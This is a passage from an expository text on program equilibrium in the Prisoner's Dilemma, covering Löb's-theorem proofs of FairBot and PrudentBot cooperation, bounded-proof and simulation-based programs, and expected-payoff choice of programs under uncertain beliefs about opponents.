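1. Suppose PA proves ψ. Then it proves □ψ → φ. It also proves □ψ, because it can verify any given proof. Together these give φ. PA can formalise this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
2. By assumption, PA also proves □φ → φ. It therefore proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ.
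3. PA has now proved ψ, so it can prove □ψ, and φ follows.

To apply the theorem to two FairBots, let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Barasz and colleagues give this proof:

1. PA proves □A → B and □B → A. This is just the definition of FairBot: if there is a proof that one cooperates, the other cooperates.
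2. PA therefore proves (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of two statements together yields a proof of each.
4. Combining lines 3 and 2, PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. Line 4 is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "A and B" in place of φ. PA therefore proves A and B.

The proofs that the two programs need therefore exist, so both programs cooperate. The argument does not require their source code to be identical. Barasz and colleagues show that it works for FairBots written in different programming languages, and even for some that search for proofs in different formal systems.

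The result is cooperation rather than defection because FairBot looks for a proof of cooperation. If two programs instead cooperated unless they found a proof that the other would defect, the same five lines would show that both defect.

Two FairBots are also in equilibrium. A player who switches to another program could earn more than 2 only by defecting while FairBot cooperates, and FairBot never cooperates with a defector.

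### PrudentBot's two checks

FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, so it gets 2 from an opponent that would have given it 3. PrudentBot, another of Barasz and colleagues' programs, avoids this by making two checks. It cooperates only if:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot; and
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, meaning that PA never proves a contradiction. The first check makes PrudentBot unexploitable. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, which fails the second check because it cooperates with DefectBot.

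The second check needs the stronger system when, for example, the opponent is FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires proving that no such proof exists. PA easily proves that DefectBot defects, so if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates, it would be inconsistent. PrudentBot's second check therefore depends on PA's consistency.

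By Löb's theorem, PA cannot prove this unless it is inconsistent. Let φ be a false statement such as 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ means that PA does not prove 0 = 1, or equivalently that PA is consistent. If PA could prove its own consistency, it could also prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA+1 has PA's consistency as an axiom, so it can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

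Once FairBot has passed the second check, only the first remains, so PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. FairBot, in turn, cooperates with PrudentBot exactly when PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot. By the same five-line argument, both cooperate. Two PrudentBots also cooperate for this reason, since PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues note that PrudentBot would no longer cooperate with itself if both checks used the same system.

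The table shows the payoff to the program at the left.

| | against FairBot | against PrudentBot | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

PrudentBot needs its test against a third program, DefectBot, to achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. FairBot and PrudentBot are both what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on whether certain statements about how its opponent acts towards it and towards simpler programs are provable. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent that never considers third programs cannot achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot unless it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

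They also give a mechanical procedure, which two of them implemented as a computer program, for finding what any two modal agents do against each other. A player who submits a modal agent and gives positive probability only to modal agents can therefore work out every outcome she needs, although no procedure could do this for all programs.

### Proofs of limited length

A program that has to return an action must stop searching at some point, so Critch gives FairBot a limit *k* on the length of the proofs it considers. He measures length in characters rather than lines, because a three-line proof is of little use if its first line is too long for any computer to store. Later work calls this version of FairBot DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

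If the limit *k* on proof length is small, DupocBot finds no proof and defects even against CooperateBot. If *k* is large, it is still not obvious that Löb's theorem helps, because the original theorem guarantees that a proof of mutual cooperation exists but doesn't bound its length, and DupocBot can't find a proof longer than *k*.

Critch proved a version of the theorem that covers this case. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of length at most *k*", and let φ(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*. In the form that Duclaux and colleagues use, the theorem says:

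If the proof system proves □ₖφ(*k*) → φ(*k*) for all *k* above some number, then φ(*k*) has a proof of length at most *k* whenever *k* is large enough.

Let φ(*k*) be the statement that DupocBot with limit *k* cooperates with a copy of itself. If φ(*k*) has a proof of length at most *k*, both copies find it and cooperate, which makes φ(*k*) true. The system can prove this for every *k* in a single proof, so the condition of the theorem holds. For all sufficiently large *k*, a proof of φ(*k*) therefore fits within the limit, and the two programs cooperate.

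The argument treats *k* as a variable and does not follow, step by step, the endless regress in which one program proves that the other proves that the first cooperates, and so on. Writing a particular value of *k* in binary takes only about log *k* symbols, and the proofs to which the argument applies grow only as a power of log *k*, so for large enough *k* they are much shorter than *k*.

Critch's main result also covers programs that differ. It requires only that a program with parameter *k* cooperate whenever there is a proof, of length at most *k* plus an allowance, that its opponent cooperates. The allowance increases with the length of the opponent's code, because merely mentioning a long program takes space in a proof. If the allowance grows fast enough and the proof system is reasonably efficient, any two such programs cooperate with each other once their parameters are large enough,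 even if the parameters are different.

One of Critch's efficiency assumptions is that the work the system needs to verify its own proofs is proportional to their length. Duclaux and colleagues replace this with a weaker bound, which they prove for a specific system. The weaker bound is enough to show that DupocBot cooperates with itself. They checked the argument in Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs, and this step takes up about 96,000 of their roughly 159,000 lines of code.

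A search through all proofs up to length *k* is finite but computationally impractical, so researchers prove theorems about what each program does instead of running the search. A player comparing candidate programs could do the same, but a program that has to act can't. The theorem also doesn't establish how large *k* has to be.

Symmetry can also settle an outcome. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is DupocBot with the two actions exchanged in its code. In Duclaux and colleagues' proof system, exchanging the actions throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. When DupocBot and CupodBot meet with the same limit, exchanging the actions in both programs turns each into the other and reverses both moves, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates. This result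 holds for every *k* and settled a question that Critch and two co-authors had left open in 2022.

A program's description can be a poor guide to its behaviour. The same 2022 paper described DIMCID, which defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection, and claimed that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for large *k*, DIMCID defects against every program. Let *p* be the statement that DIMCID defects and *q* the statement that its opponent does. DIMCID searches for a proof of "if not *p*, then *q*", which is equivalent to "*p* or *q*". A proof of *p* would also give a proof of "*p* or *q*", so DIMCID would defect. Thus if *p* is provable, *p* is true, and it follows by Löb's theorem that *p* is provable, whatever *q* is. A player who relied on DIMCID's description to predict its responses would have the wrong figures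 in her table.

### Simulation with a chance of stopping

Proofs are of little use if the opponent's code is hard to reason about. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a large neural network, whose output may be impossible to prove anything about. Such a program can still be run, and a small change to Copycat prevents the endless regress.

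Oesterheld proposed the ε-grounded FairBot in 2019 and described it again in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program with its own code as the input and returns the same action that the opponent's program returns.

Suppose both players submit this program. Each run ends immediately with probability ε and otherwise starts another run. The probability that the resulting chain contains exactly *n* runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ε, so the chain eventually ends with probability 1 and has an average length of 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the average is ten runs, and the chance of more than 50 is about 0.5 per cent.

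The last run in the chain cooperates, because a run ends the chain only by cooperating without looking. The run that started it copies this action, and so does each earlier run, back to the first. The two programs therefore always cooperate, however small ε is. The same result follows from the equation *x* = ε + (1 − ε)*x*, where *x* is the probability that each program cooperates. Its only solution is *x* = 1. Without ε, the equation would be *x* = *x*, which is true for any *x*. This is why the actions of two Copycats were undetermined.

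To see whether the pair is an equilibrium, suppose player 2 submits the ε-grounded FairBot and player 1 submits a program that defects against it with probability *d*. When player 2's program simulates player 1's, the simulated program receives the same input as the real one, so it also defects with probability *d*. Player 2's program therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)(1 − *d*), which equals 1 − (1 − ε)*d*.

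In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a player's expected payoff is three times the probability that the other cooperates, minus the probability that she cooperates herself. Player 1 therefore gets

3(1 − (1 − ε)*d*) − (1 − *d*) = 2 − *d*(2 − 3ε)

If ε is less than 2/3, any defection lowers her payoff. If ε is exactly 2/3, she gets 2 whatever she does. If ε is greater, she does best by always defecting. The pair is therefore an equilibrium for every positive ε up to 2/3.

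This matches the evidential threshold for the psychological twin, *a* − *b* > 1/3. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability 1 if player 1's program cooperates and with probability ε if player 1's program defects, so *a* − *b* is 1 − ε. The player can work out *a* and *b* from the code, whereas she had to guess them for the twin.

A smaller ε deters defection more strongly but makes the chain of runs longer. DefectBot, which always defects, gets an average of 3ε against the program, or 0.3 when ε is 0.1 and 1.5 when ε is 0.5. The program is slightly exploitable, unlike DupocBot, because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε and so gets −ε on average.

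One simulation is enough here because the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs are additive. Cooper and colleagues give a game in which one simulation is not enough. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's once and sends the money only if that run returns $4. If player 2's program keeps everything with probability *g*, player 2 expects (1 − *g*)(2 + 4*g*), which is $2.25 when *g* is 1/4, compared with $2 for always returning $4. She gains because her program sometimes returns the money in the simulation and then keeps it in the real run.

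In Cooper and colleagues' solution, player 1's program runs player 2's program twice, independently, and sends the money only if both runs return $4. If *g* is the probability that player 2's program doesn't return the $4, her expected payoff is (1 − *g*)²(2 + 4*g*), which is highest at $2, when *g* = 0. If her program always returns the money without simulating anything, there is no regress either.

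### Simulation with three or more players

With three players, the simplest extension is for each program to run both of the others with probability 1 − ε. Each run then starts 2(1 − ε) further runs on average, so the expected total number of runs is infinite if ε is 1/2 or less.

If ε is below 1/2, the process may never end. Let *h* be the probability that it halts. Then *h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*², because a run that doesn't stop immediately halts only if both of the runs it starts halt. The solutions are *h* = 1 and *h* = ε/(1 − ε), and Cooper and colleagues prove that the probability of halting cannot exceed the smaller one, which is 1/9 when ε = 0.1.

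Sometimes a program only needs to simulate one of the other players, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues consider a three-player dilemma in which each player gives 1 to everyone, including herself, or keeps 2 for herself. If each program copies a randomly chosen opponent, universal cooperation is an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3. The programs don't need to find out who defected first, because defecting punishes everyone.

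In another game, players 2 and 3 can each give 3 to everyone or defect by taking 8 for themselves, and player 1 can punish one of them by transferring 3 from that player to the other. To punish the right player, player 1's program has to identify who started the defection. If it runs player 2's program and that program defects, player 2 may have started it or may be responding to a defection by player 3, so a single simulation does not show which of them to punish.

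Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. This count is *T*. If *T* is 0, the program acts immediately. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on versions of the sequence with between 1 and *T* numbers removed from the beginning. Every simulated program therefore gets a smaller count than the program that started it, so the simulations can be nested at most *T* levels deep.

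Together, the simulations resemble the record of a repeated game. Programs with a count of 0 play the first round, those with a count of 1 play the second after seeing the first, and so on. A program can go through the whole record and punish whoever deviated first. A simulated program cannot tell how many rounds will follow its own, so it can't behave well only when it is being simulated.

The number of runs still grows very quickly. With three players and *T* = 10, a program that repeats every calculation starts 4¹⁰ − 1 runs, or just over a million. Only 30 of these are different, one for each player in each of the ten rounds. Storing and reusing each result makes the expected running time finite, and it then grows only as a power of 1/ε, provided the programs' rules for responding to the record are quick to compute.

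Cooper and colleagues prove that, with shared random numbers, these simulation-based programs can sustain in equilibrium any combination of average payoffs the players could achieve together, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on her. Tennenholtz proved a similar result in 2004 using programs that compare texts, but the simulation-based programs don't require players to match each other's code.

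Simulation can do less when the programs don't share random numbers. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects alone, that pirate gets 14 and the other two get nothing, unless both of them hire a lawyer, in which case all three get 9. Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4. Each of the other two programs independently detects this in its simulations with probability at most 3/4, so one may hire the lawyer while the other cooperates. The other two could instead respond by defecting, but with either response, pirate 1 can expect at least 10 21/32 pieces, more than the 10 from mutual cooperation.

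Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, full cooperation among the pirates cannot be sustained by programs that run their opponents' code but make no other use of it, as long as no program punishes the others by running forever. This difficulty disappears if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action, as in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma and the game in which player 1 does the punishing. In the latter game, cooperation is an equilibrium for ε below 1/6, even if each program has its own random numbers.

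### When a failed search is too costly to prove

Proof-based programs also leave some outcomes undecided, which Duclaux and colleagues trace to a single problem. They illustrate it with CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof of length at most *k* that its opponent's source code is identical to CupodBot's. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

Suppose CupodTrollBot meets DupocBot, and both have the same limit *k*. DupocBot is not CupodBot, so CupodTrollBot's search for a proof that it is will fail, and CupodTrollBot will cooperate, whatever *k* is. DupocBot needs a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates. Since CupodTrollBot cooperates only because its search fails, DupocBot must find a proof, within length *k*, that a search of length *k* finds nothing.

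Such a proof always exists, because there are only finitely many candidates to check. But checking them one by one would make the proof far longer than *k*, and no general method can make it short enough. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof of length at most *k* that AntiBot defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

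- If AntiBot found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof would be of a false statement. A sound system has no such proofs, so the search fails and AntiBot defects.
- Now suppose that whenever a search of length *k* failed, a proof of length at most *k* could show what the searching program did as a result. There would then be a proof of that length that AntiBot defects. AntiBot would have found it, so the search would not have failed.

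The supposition must therefore be false. Like the program that did the opposite of what a universal predictor predicted, AntiBot refutes only a general claim, and a short proof might still exist for CupodTrollBot. Duclaux and colleagues connect that question to an open problem in logic about how long a proof a system needs to show that none of its proofs of length at most *n* reaches a contradiction. Logicians know that the length must grow at least as fast as some positive power of *n*, but not whether about *n* symbols would be enough. If DupocBot's search succeeded for large *k*, the system could prove in roughly *k* symbols that none of its proofs of length up to about *k* reaches a contradiction.

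If the proof doesn't fit within the limit, DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot cooperates and gets −1. If it fits, both cooperate and get 2. Duclaux and colleagues studied all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program's pairing with itself. They settled 69 of them, and the other nine depend on whether similar proofs fit. Their main results assume that the proofs don't fit, and they repeat much of the analysis assuming that they do.

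PrudentBot faces the same problem when its proofs have a length limit. Its second check requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. If the opponent is DupocBot or another PrudentBot, this means proving that the opponent's own search for a proof fails. The unlimited version can use PA+1 for this check, but the version that Duclaux and colleagues study uses one proof system and one length limit for both checks. Two PrudentBots cooperate with each other if the proof fits within that limit and defect otherwise, and so do PrudentBot and DupocBot.

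A player can thus know which program her opponent is running and still be unsure what it will do. Wei Dai left this kind of uncertainty to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", and the player can treat it as another probability. If *w* is her probability that the short proof exists, DupocBot's expected payoff against CupodTrollBot is 2*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 − *w*, so she gets at least 2 whether or not the proof exists. For PrudentBot against its own copy, the expected payoff is 2*w*, which ranges from 0 to 2.

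## Choosing a program against a distribution over opponents

Once a player knows how each program her opponent might submit would respond to hers, she can weight those responses by how likely she thinks each program is. She submits her program without knowing what her opponent submits, but the two programs then read each other's code, so hers can act on information she lacked when she chose it.

### The expected payoff of a program

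Let X be a program the player might submit and Y a program her opponent might submit. Write P(Y) for the probability she gives to Y, and X(Y) for the action that X takes on reading Y. The expected payoff of X is

V(X) = Σ P(Y) · u(X(Y), Y(X))

where u is her payoff in the base game. For each Y, she works out the pair of actions that the two programs would take and multiplies her payoff from that pair by the probability of Y. She adds up the results and submits the program with the highest total.

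DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, use this rule to study what they call subjective equilibria, in which each player's program maximises expected payoff given that player's own, possibly mistaken, beliefs.

If the programs randomise, u becomes an average over their random choices. Every pair of programs also has to halt. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoff undefined for a pair that doesn't, so one candidate that makes X run forever would leave V(X) undefined, however unlikely that candidate is. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* mentions the alternative of counting a program that never halts as defecting.

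### Three possible opponents

Suppose the player assigns probability *p* to CooperateBot, *q* to DefectBot and *r* to FairBot, with *p* + *q* + *r* = 1. FairBot and PrudentBot are the idealised versions, which can search through proofs of any length. The table shows what four programs would earn in the Prisoner's Dilemma above.

| Program submitted | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | Expected payoff |
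|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3*p* |
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2*p* − *q* + 2*r* |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2*p* + 2*r* |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3*p* + 2*r* |

FairBot earns *q* more than CooperateBot because it doesn't cooperate with DefectBot. If running the proof search reduced FairBot's payoff by more than *q*, CooperateBot would be the better choice. Compared with DefectBot, FairBot gains 2*r* by cooperating with another FairBot but loses *p* by cooperating with CooperateBot, so it is better when 2*r* exceeds *p*.

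| Program submitted | *p*, *q*, *r* = 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | *p*, *q*, *r* = 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| CooperateBot | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| FairBot | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| PrudentBot | 1.3 | 1.9 |

FairBot does better than DefectBot with the first set of probabilities and worse with the second. The chance of meeting another FairBot is 0.2 in both cases, but unconditional cooperators are more common in the second, which makes defection more attractive.

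PrudentBot comes first in both cases. The most any program can get is 3 from CooperateBot, 0 from DefectBot and 2 from FairBot, which never cooperates with a defector. PrudentBot gets all three maximums, so a player who can submit it can't do better with another program, whatever the values of *p*, *q* and *r*.

Some readers may dislike PrudentBot for exploiting CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues respond with the example of someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. One can describe this as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate by spreading it.

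PrudentBot's lead is less secure when programs limit the length of their proofs. If it uses a single limit for both checks, it cooperates with DupocBot, the limited version of FairBot, only if the short proof discussed earlier exists. Let *w* be the player's probability that it exists, and let *r* now be the probability of DupocBot. If the limits are large, PrudentBot earns 3*p* + 2*rw* and DupocBot earns 2*p* + 2*r*, so PrudentBot does better when *p* exceeds 2*r*(1 − *w*). With the first set of probabilities, this requires *w* to be above 0.25. With the second, PrudentBot does better even if *w* is 0.

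### Adding someone else's CliqueBot

The opponent might also have submitted a CliqueBot that someone else wrote. Let *c* be the probability of this, so that *p*, *q*, *r* and *c* now add up to 1. A player who doesn't have this CliqueBot's text can treat it as a DefectBot, because it cooperates only with its own exact text. It therefore defects against all four programs in the table. CooperateBot gets −1 against it, while the other three defect in return and get 0.

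Whether the new candidate changes her choice depends on which probabilities she lowers to make room for it. If she lowers *p*, *q* and *r* in the same proportion, FairBot and DefectBot keep their order. But she might have set *r* at 0.2 because she expected one opponent in five to cooperate conditionally. If she now thinks half of those opponents would be CliqueBots, *r* and *c* are both 0.1. With *p* still at 0.3, DefectBot earns 0.9 and FairBot only 0.8. Her original *r* was too high because it included opponents that would cooperate with some programs but not with hers.

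If she does have the CliqueBot's text, she can submit a copy of it. The copy gets 3 from CooperateBot and 2 from the other CliqueBot. It gets 0 from FairBot, because it defects against FairBot's unfamiliar text, so FairBot finds no proof that it cooperates. Its expected payoff is 3*p* + 2*c* and PrudentBot's is 3*p* + 2*r*, so the copy is the better choice of the two if *c* is greater than *r*.

No program can get 2 from both FairBot and the CliqueBot, because the CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and those copies defect against FairBot. The player could ignore the probabilities when PrudentBot was the best response to every candidate, but now she has to compare *c* with *r*.

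### The copy assumption as a special case

The copy assumption amounts to putting all the weight on one's own program. Each program then plays only against itself, and the formula becomes

V(X) = u(X(X), X(X))

Against a copy of itself, CooperateBot, CliqueBot, FairBot or PrudentBot earns 2, and DefectBot earns 0. The copy assumption therefore rules out DefectBot but gives no reason to prefer any of the others to CooperateBot. If the player chooses CooperateBot and her opponent comes from the three-program list, her expected payoff is *p* + *q* lower than with PrudentBot, which is the kind of loss Binmore warned about. The difference is 0.8 for either set of numbers.

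Under the copy assumption, the player assumes a different opponent program for each option she considers, so the assumption is not a single belief over programs. Suppose instead that her belief is fixed. She plans to submit CooperateBot and is certain that her opponent has submitted it too. Against that opponent, DefectBot would earn 3 rather than 2, so she should change her plan.

A plan passes this test exactly when two copies of the program form a program equilibrium. FairBot, PrudentBot and CliqueBot all pass, but so does DefectBot. Mutual defection is therefore still possible when an agent is certain that it faces a copy and treats the copy's code as fixed.

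### When the opponent cannot read the program

Now suppose the opponent's program cannot read the player's. The opponent may still be running any program on her list, although FairBot would need a default action for when it has no code to examine. Whatever that default is, the opponent's action no longer depends on the program she submits.

As in the ordinary dilemma, defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating against every candidate, so it also earns 1 more on average, whatever the distribution. For example, if FairBot defects by default and *p* is 0.3, defecting earns 0.9 on average and cooperating earns −0.1. This assumes that her choice is not evidence about which candidate she faces, as it might be for twins.

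A belief about the opponent's code therefore supports cooperation here only if the code responds to hers. With these payoffs, any program earns three times the probability that the opponent cooperates with it, minus the probability that it cooperates itself. Its advantage over DefectBot is

V(X) − V(DefectBot) = 3*g* − *h*

where *g* is the extra probability that the opponent cooperates because she submitted X instead of DefectBot, and *h* is the probability that X cooperates. Without reading, *g* is 0 and cooperation can only lose. With reading, the three possible opponents give the following results.

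| Program submitted | Extra cooperation received, *g* | Cooperation given, *h* | Advantage over DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | *r* | 1 | 3*r* − 1 |
| FairBot | *r* | *p* + *r* | 2*r* − *p* |
| PrudentBot | *r* | *r* | 2*r* |

All three programs get cooperation from FairBot and no other opponent. PrudentBot does best because it cooperates only when doing so affects what the opponent does. CooperateBot does better than DefectBot only if *r* exceeds 1/3, which is also the threshold for cooperating with a psychological twin under EDT. But a causal decision theorist can accept the same calculation, because *r* is the probability that the opponent responds to her code.

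Duclaux and colleagues tested cases between no reading and full reading. They gave each program partial information about its opponent and had it cooperate only if the probability of facing an opponent it would normally cooperate with was at least *α*. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. When the information reflected how programs behave and *α* was 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, and full cooperation became an equilibrium at 0.48. Full cooperation required a transparency of only 0.14 when *α* was 0.5, but full transparency when *α* was 1.

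### How the list of programs affects the ranking

PrudentBot was the best choice against CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot, but no program is best against every possible opponent. Barasz and colleagues point out that for any program X, someone could write another that cooperates with everything except X. More generally, a program can cooperate or defect based on any feature of its opponent's code, however irrelevant.

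"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" gives the example of TrollBot, which cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot all get 0. Suppose the player gives probability 0.2 to CooperateBot, 0.3 to DefectBot, 0.2 to FairBot and 0.3 to TrollBot. CooperateBot then has the highest expected payoff of the four programs, at 1.1, followed by PrudentBot at 1.0. CooperateBot does best because it cooperates with DefectBot, which was its main weakness before.

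When two programs have similar expected payoffs, much smaller probabilities can change which one is better. Duclaux and colleagues include a program called DupocTrollBot, which cooperates with everything except DupocBot's exact code. When *p*, *q* and *r* are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, with DupocBot in place of FairBot, moving a probability *t* from DefectBot to DupocTrollBot leaves DupocBot's expected payoff at 1.0 but raises DefectBot's from 0.9 to 0.9 + 3*t*. DefectBot is therefore better if *t* is more than 1/30.

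The player could get around DupocTrollBot by making a trivial change to DupocBot's text. DupocTrollBot would then cooperate with her program, giving her at least 2, and ordinary DupocBots with large enough limits would still cooperate with her too. But she would need to know which text to avoid. The change also wouldn't help against TrollBot, which responds to what a program does. Barasz and colleagues state without proof that if two modal agents behave differently towards some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with one and defects against the other.

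A longer list can make the ranking less sensitive to any single program, though not by much. Suppose the player gives equal weight to each of the eight programs in Duclaux and colleagues' main library. According to their table of outcomes, DupocBot would earn 1.875 on average and DefectBot 0.75. Second place, with 1.625, would go to TitForTatBot, which does whatever its opponent does against CooperateBot. If she adds DupocTrollBot and CupodTrollBot to the list, again with equal weights, DupocBot's lead over TitForTatBot shrinks to 1.8 against 1.7. If she then makes DupocTrollBot twice as likely as each of the others, TitForTatBot wins by about 1.73 to 1.64. (These figures use their main assumption that the undecided proofs don't fit within the length limit.)

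Duclaux and colleagues found a smaller effect when they simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. All 1,000 of their random starting populations reached full cooperation with the eight-program library, and 97.5 per cent did with the two trolls added. Programs that earn less than average become rarer in such a simulation, whereas a player who chooses once faces her opponents in whatever proportions they come.

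They also kept their library small because they were studying equilibria, which do not change when a strictly dominated program is added to a game. That reason does not apply to the player's problem, because an opponent might submit a dominated program by mistake, and the player's best choice may depend on how likely she thinks that is.

DiGiovanni and colleagues give an example in which sensitivity to exact code leaves both players worse off. Two people have AI assistants that must agree on one of three time slots for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, slot 2 is worth 1 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both players get 0.

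Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2's program will choose slot 2, except that with probability *x* it gives way if it reads the exact code "always Slot 1". Submitting that code earns her 3*x* in expectation. Any other code is certain to face slot 2 and earns at most 1, so she should submit "always Slot 1" if *x* is above 1/3. If player 2 has the corresponding belief about her, he submits "always Slot 2" and they both get 0. Each has maximised expected payoff given their beliefs, but neither submitted the yielding program that the other thought possible.

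DiGiovanni and colleagues propose to remedy this by adding a renegotiation clause to each program. If both programs have the clause and agree on an outcome at least as good for both players as the one they would otherwise reach, they switch to it. Here, they could switch to slot 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player loses nothing in expectation by adding the clause, as long as she is certain that no opponent will punish her program for containing it.

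Taken literally, the program that gives way in their own example breaks this condition. It gives way only to the exact text "always Slot 1". If player 1 adds a clause to that text and the other program has no clause of its own, she gets 0 from it instead of 3.

Barasz and colleagues nevertheless think PrudentBot is good enough for the modal agents one might expect to meet. In their view, some opponents will ignore predictions, as CooperateBot and DefectBot do, and others will respond to them sensibly, as FairBot and PrudentBot do, but nobody should expect a TrollBot to arise naturally. This is a claim about which programs deserve a high probability, and they leave open whether anyone can formalize the reasoning behind it.

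## Where the probabilities over programs come from

The calculations so far took the probabilities of the candidate programs as given. A player can revise them with Bayes' rule when she learns something about her opponent, but she needs a prior to start from. Finding a good prior is especially hard when her opponent is also choosing a program using a prior about her.

### Updating on what the opponent does

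Suppose the player starts with a probability of 0.3 on CooperateBot, 0.5 on DefectBot and 0.2 on the idealised FairBot. Before submitting anything, she sees her opponent's program cooperate with a program she knows is CooperateBot. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies each prior probability by the probability that the candidate would cooperate with CooperateBot, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

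| Candidate | Prior | Probability of cooperating with CooperateBot | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| DefectBot | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With the new probabilities, PrudentBot has an expected payoff of 2.6, FairBot and CooperateBot both have 2.0, and DefectBot has 1.8. CooperateBot now does as well as FairBot because she has ruled out DefectBot.

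Repeating the test would not change the 3 to 2 odds between the remaining candidates, because both are certain to cooperate with CooperateBot. She needs a test on which they differ, such as a match against DefectBot, where CooperateBot would cooperate and FairBot would defect. A single observation of that match would identify the program.

Repeating a test does help when the candidates have different probabilities of passing it. For example, the ε-grounded FairBot could replace FairBot as a candidate. It cooperates with DefectBot one time in ten if ε is 0.1. If the opponent cooperates with DefectBot once, the probability of CooperateBot rises from 0.6 to about 0.94. A second cooperation raises it to about 0.99.

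Updating by Bayes' rule never gives any probability to a program that the player left off her list. Suppose the opponent is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, as FairBot does. After both tests the player is certain that she faces FairBot, so she submits PrudentBot, expecting a payoff of 2, and gets 0.

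A third test, against a known FairBot, would have revealed the mistake, because TrollBot defects in that test and FairBot cooperates. But the result would have ruled out every candidate on her list, so Bayes' rule could not have given her new probabilities. If she had moved 0.01 of probability from DefectBot to TrollBot at the start, TrollBot would have had a probability of about 0.05 after two tests and 1 after three.

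### Inferring aims when the code is hidden

The player above could list her opponent's possible programs and work out what each would do. When that isn't feasible, she may still be able to infer her opponent's goals. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, simulated players who do this. Each player chooses actions that maximise a utility function the others cannot see, but occasionally acts at random by mistake.

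A Selfish player values only its own payoff, and an Altruistic player values everyone's payoff equally. The third type, the Bayesian Reciprocator, has the utility function

Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ Rⱼ · Bᵢⱼ

where Rᵢ is its own payoff, the sum runs over the other players, and Bᵢⱼ is its probability that player *j* is a Bayesian Reciprocator too. If it can pay 1 to give another player 3, it does so when 3Bᵢⱼ exceeds 1, so Bᵢⱼ must be above 1/3. This is the same threshold as for the psychological twin, but for a different reason. The Reciprocator cares about the other player's payoff, whereas the player in the Prisoner's Dilemma here cares only about her own.

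The Reciprocator starts with a probability of 0.5 that another player is of its own type, so it gives at first. If the population has only these three types, it assigns 0.25 each to Selfish and Altruistic. If the other player also gives, and errors are rare enough to ignore, the Reciprocator can rule out Selfish and assigns 2/3 to its own type and 1/3 to Altruistic. Further giving leaves these odds unchanged, as further matches against CooperateBot did above.

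In the simulations, Reciprocators recognised Selfish players within a few interactions but took longer to tell Altruistic players from other Reciprocators. They made this distinction faster when they could watch other pairs, because an Altruistic player keeps giving even to players known to be selfish. Testing a program against DefectBot serves the same purpose.

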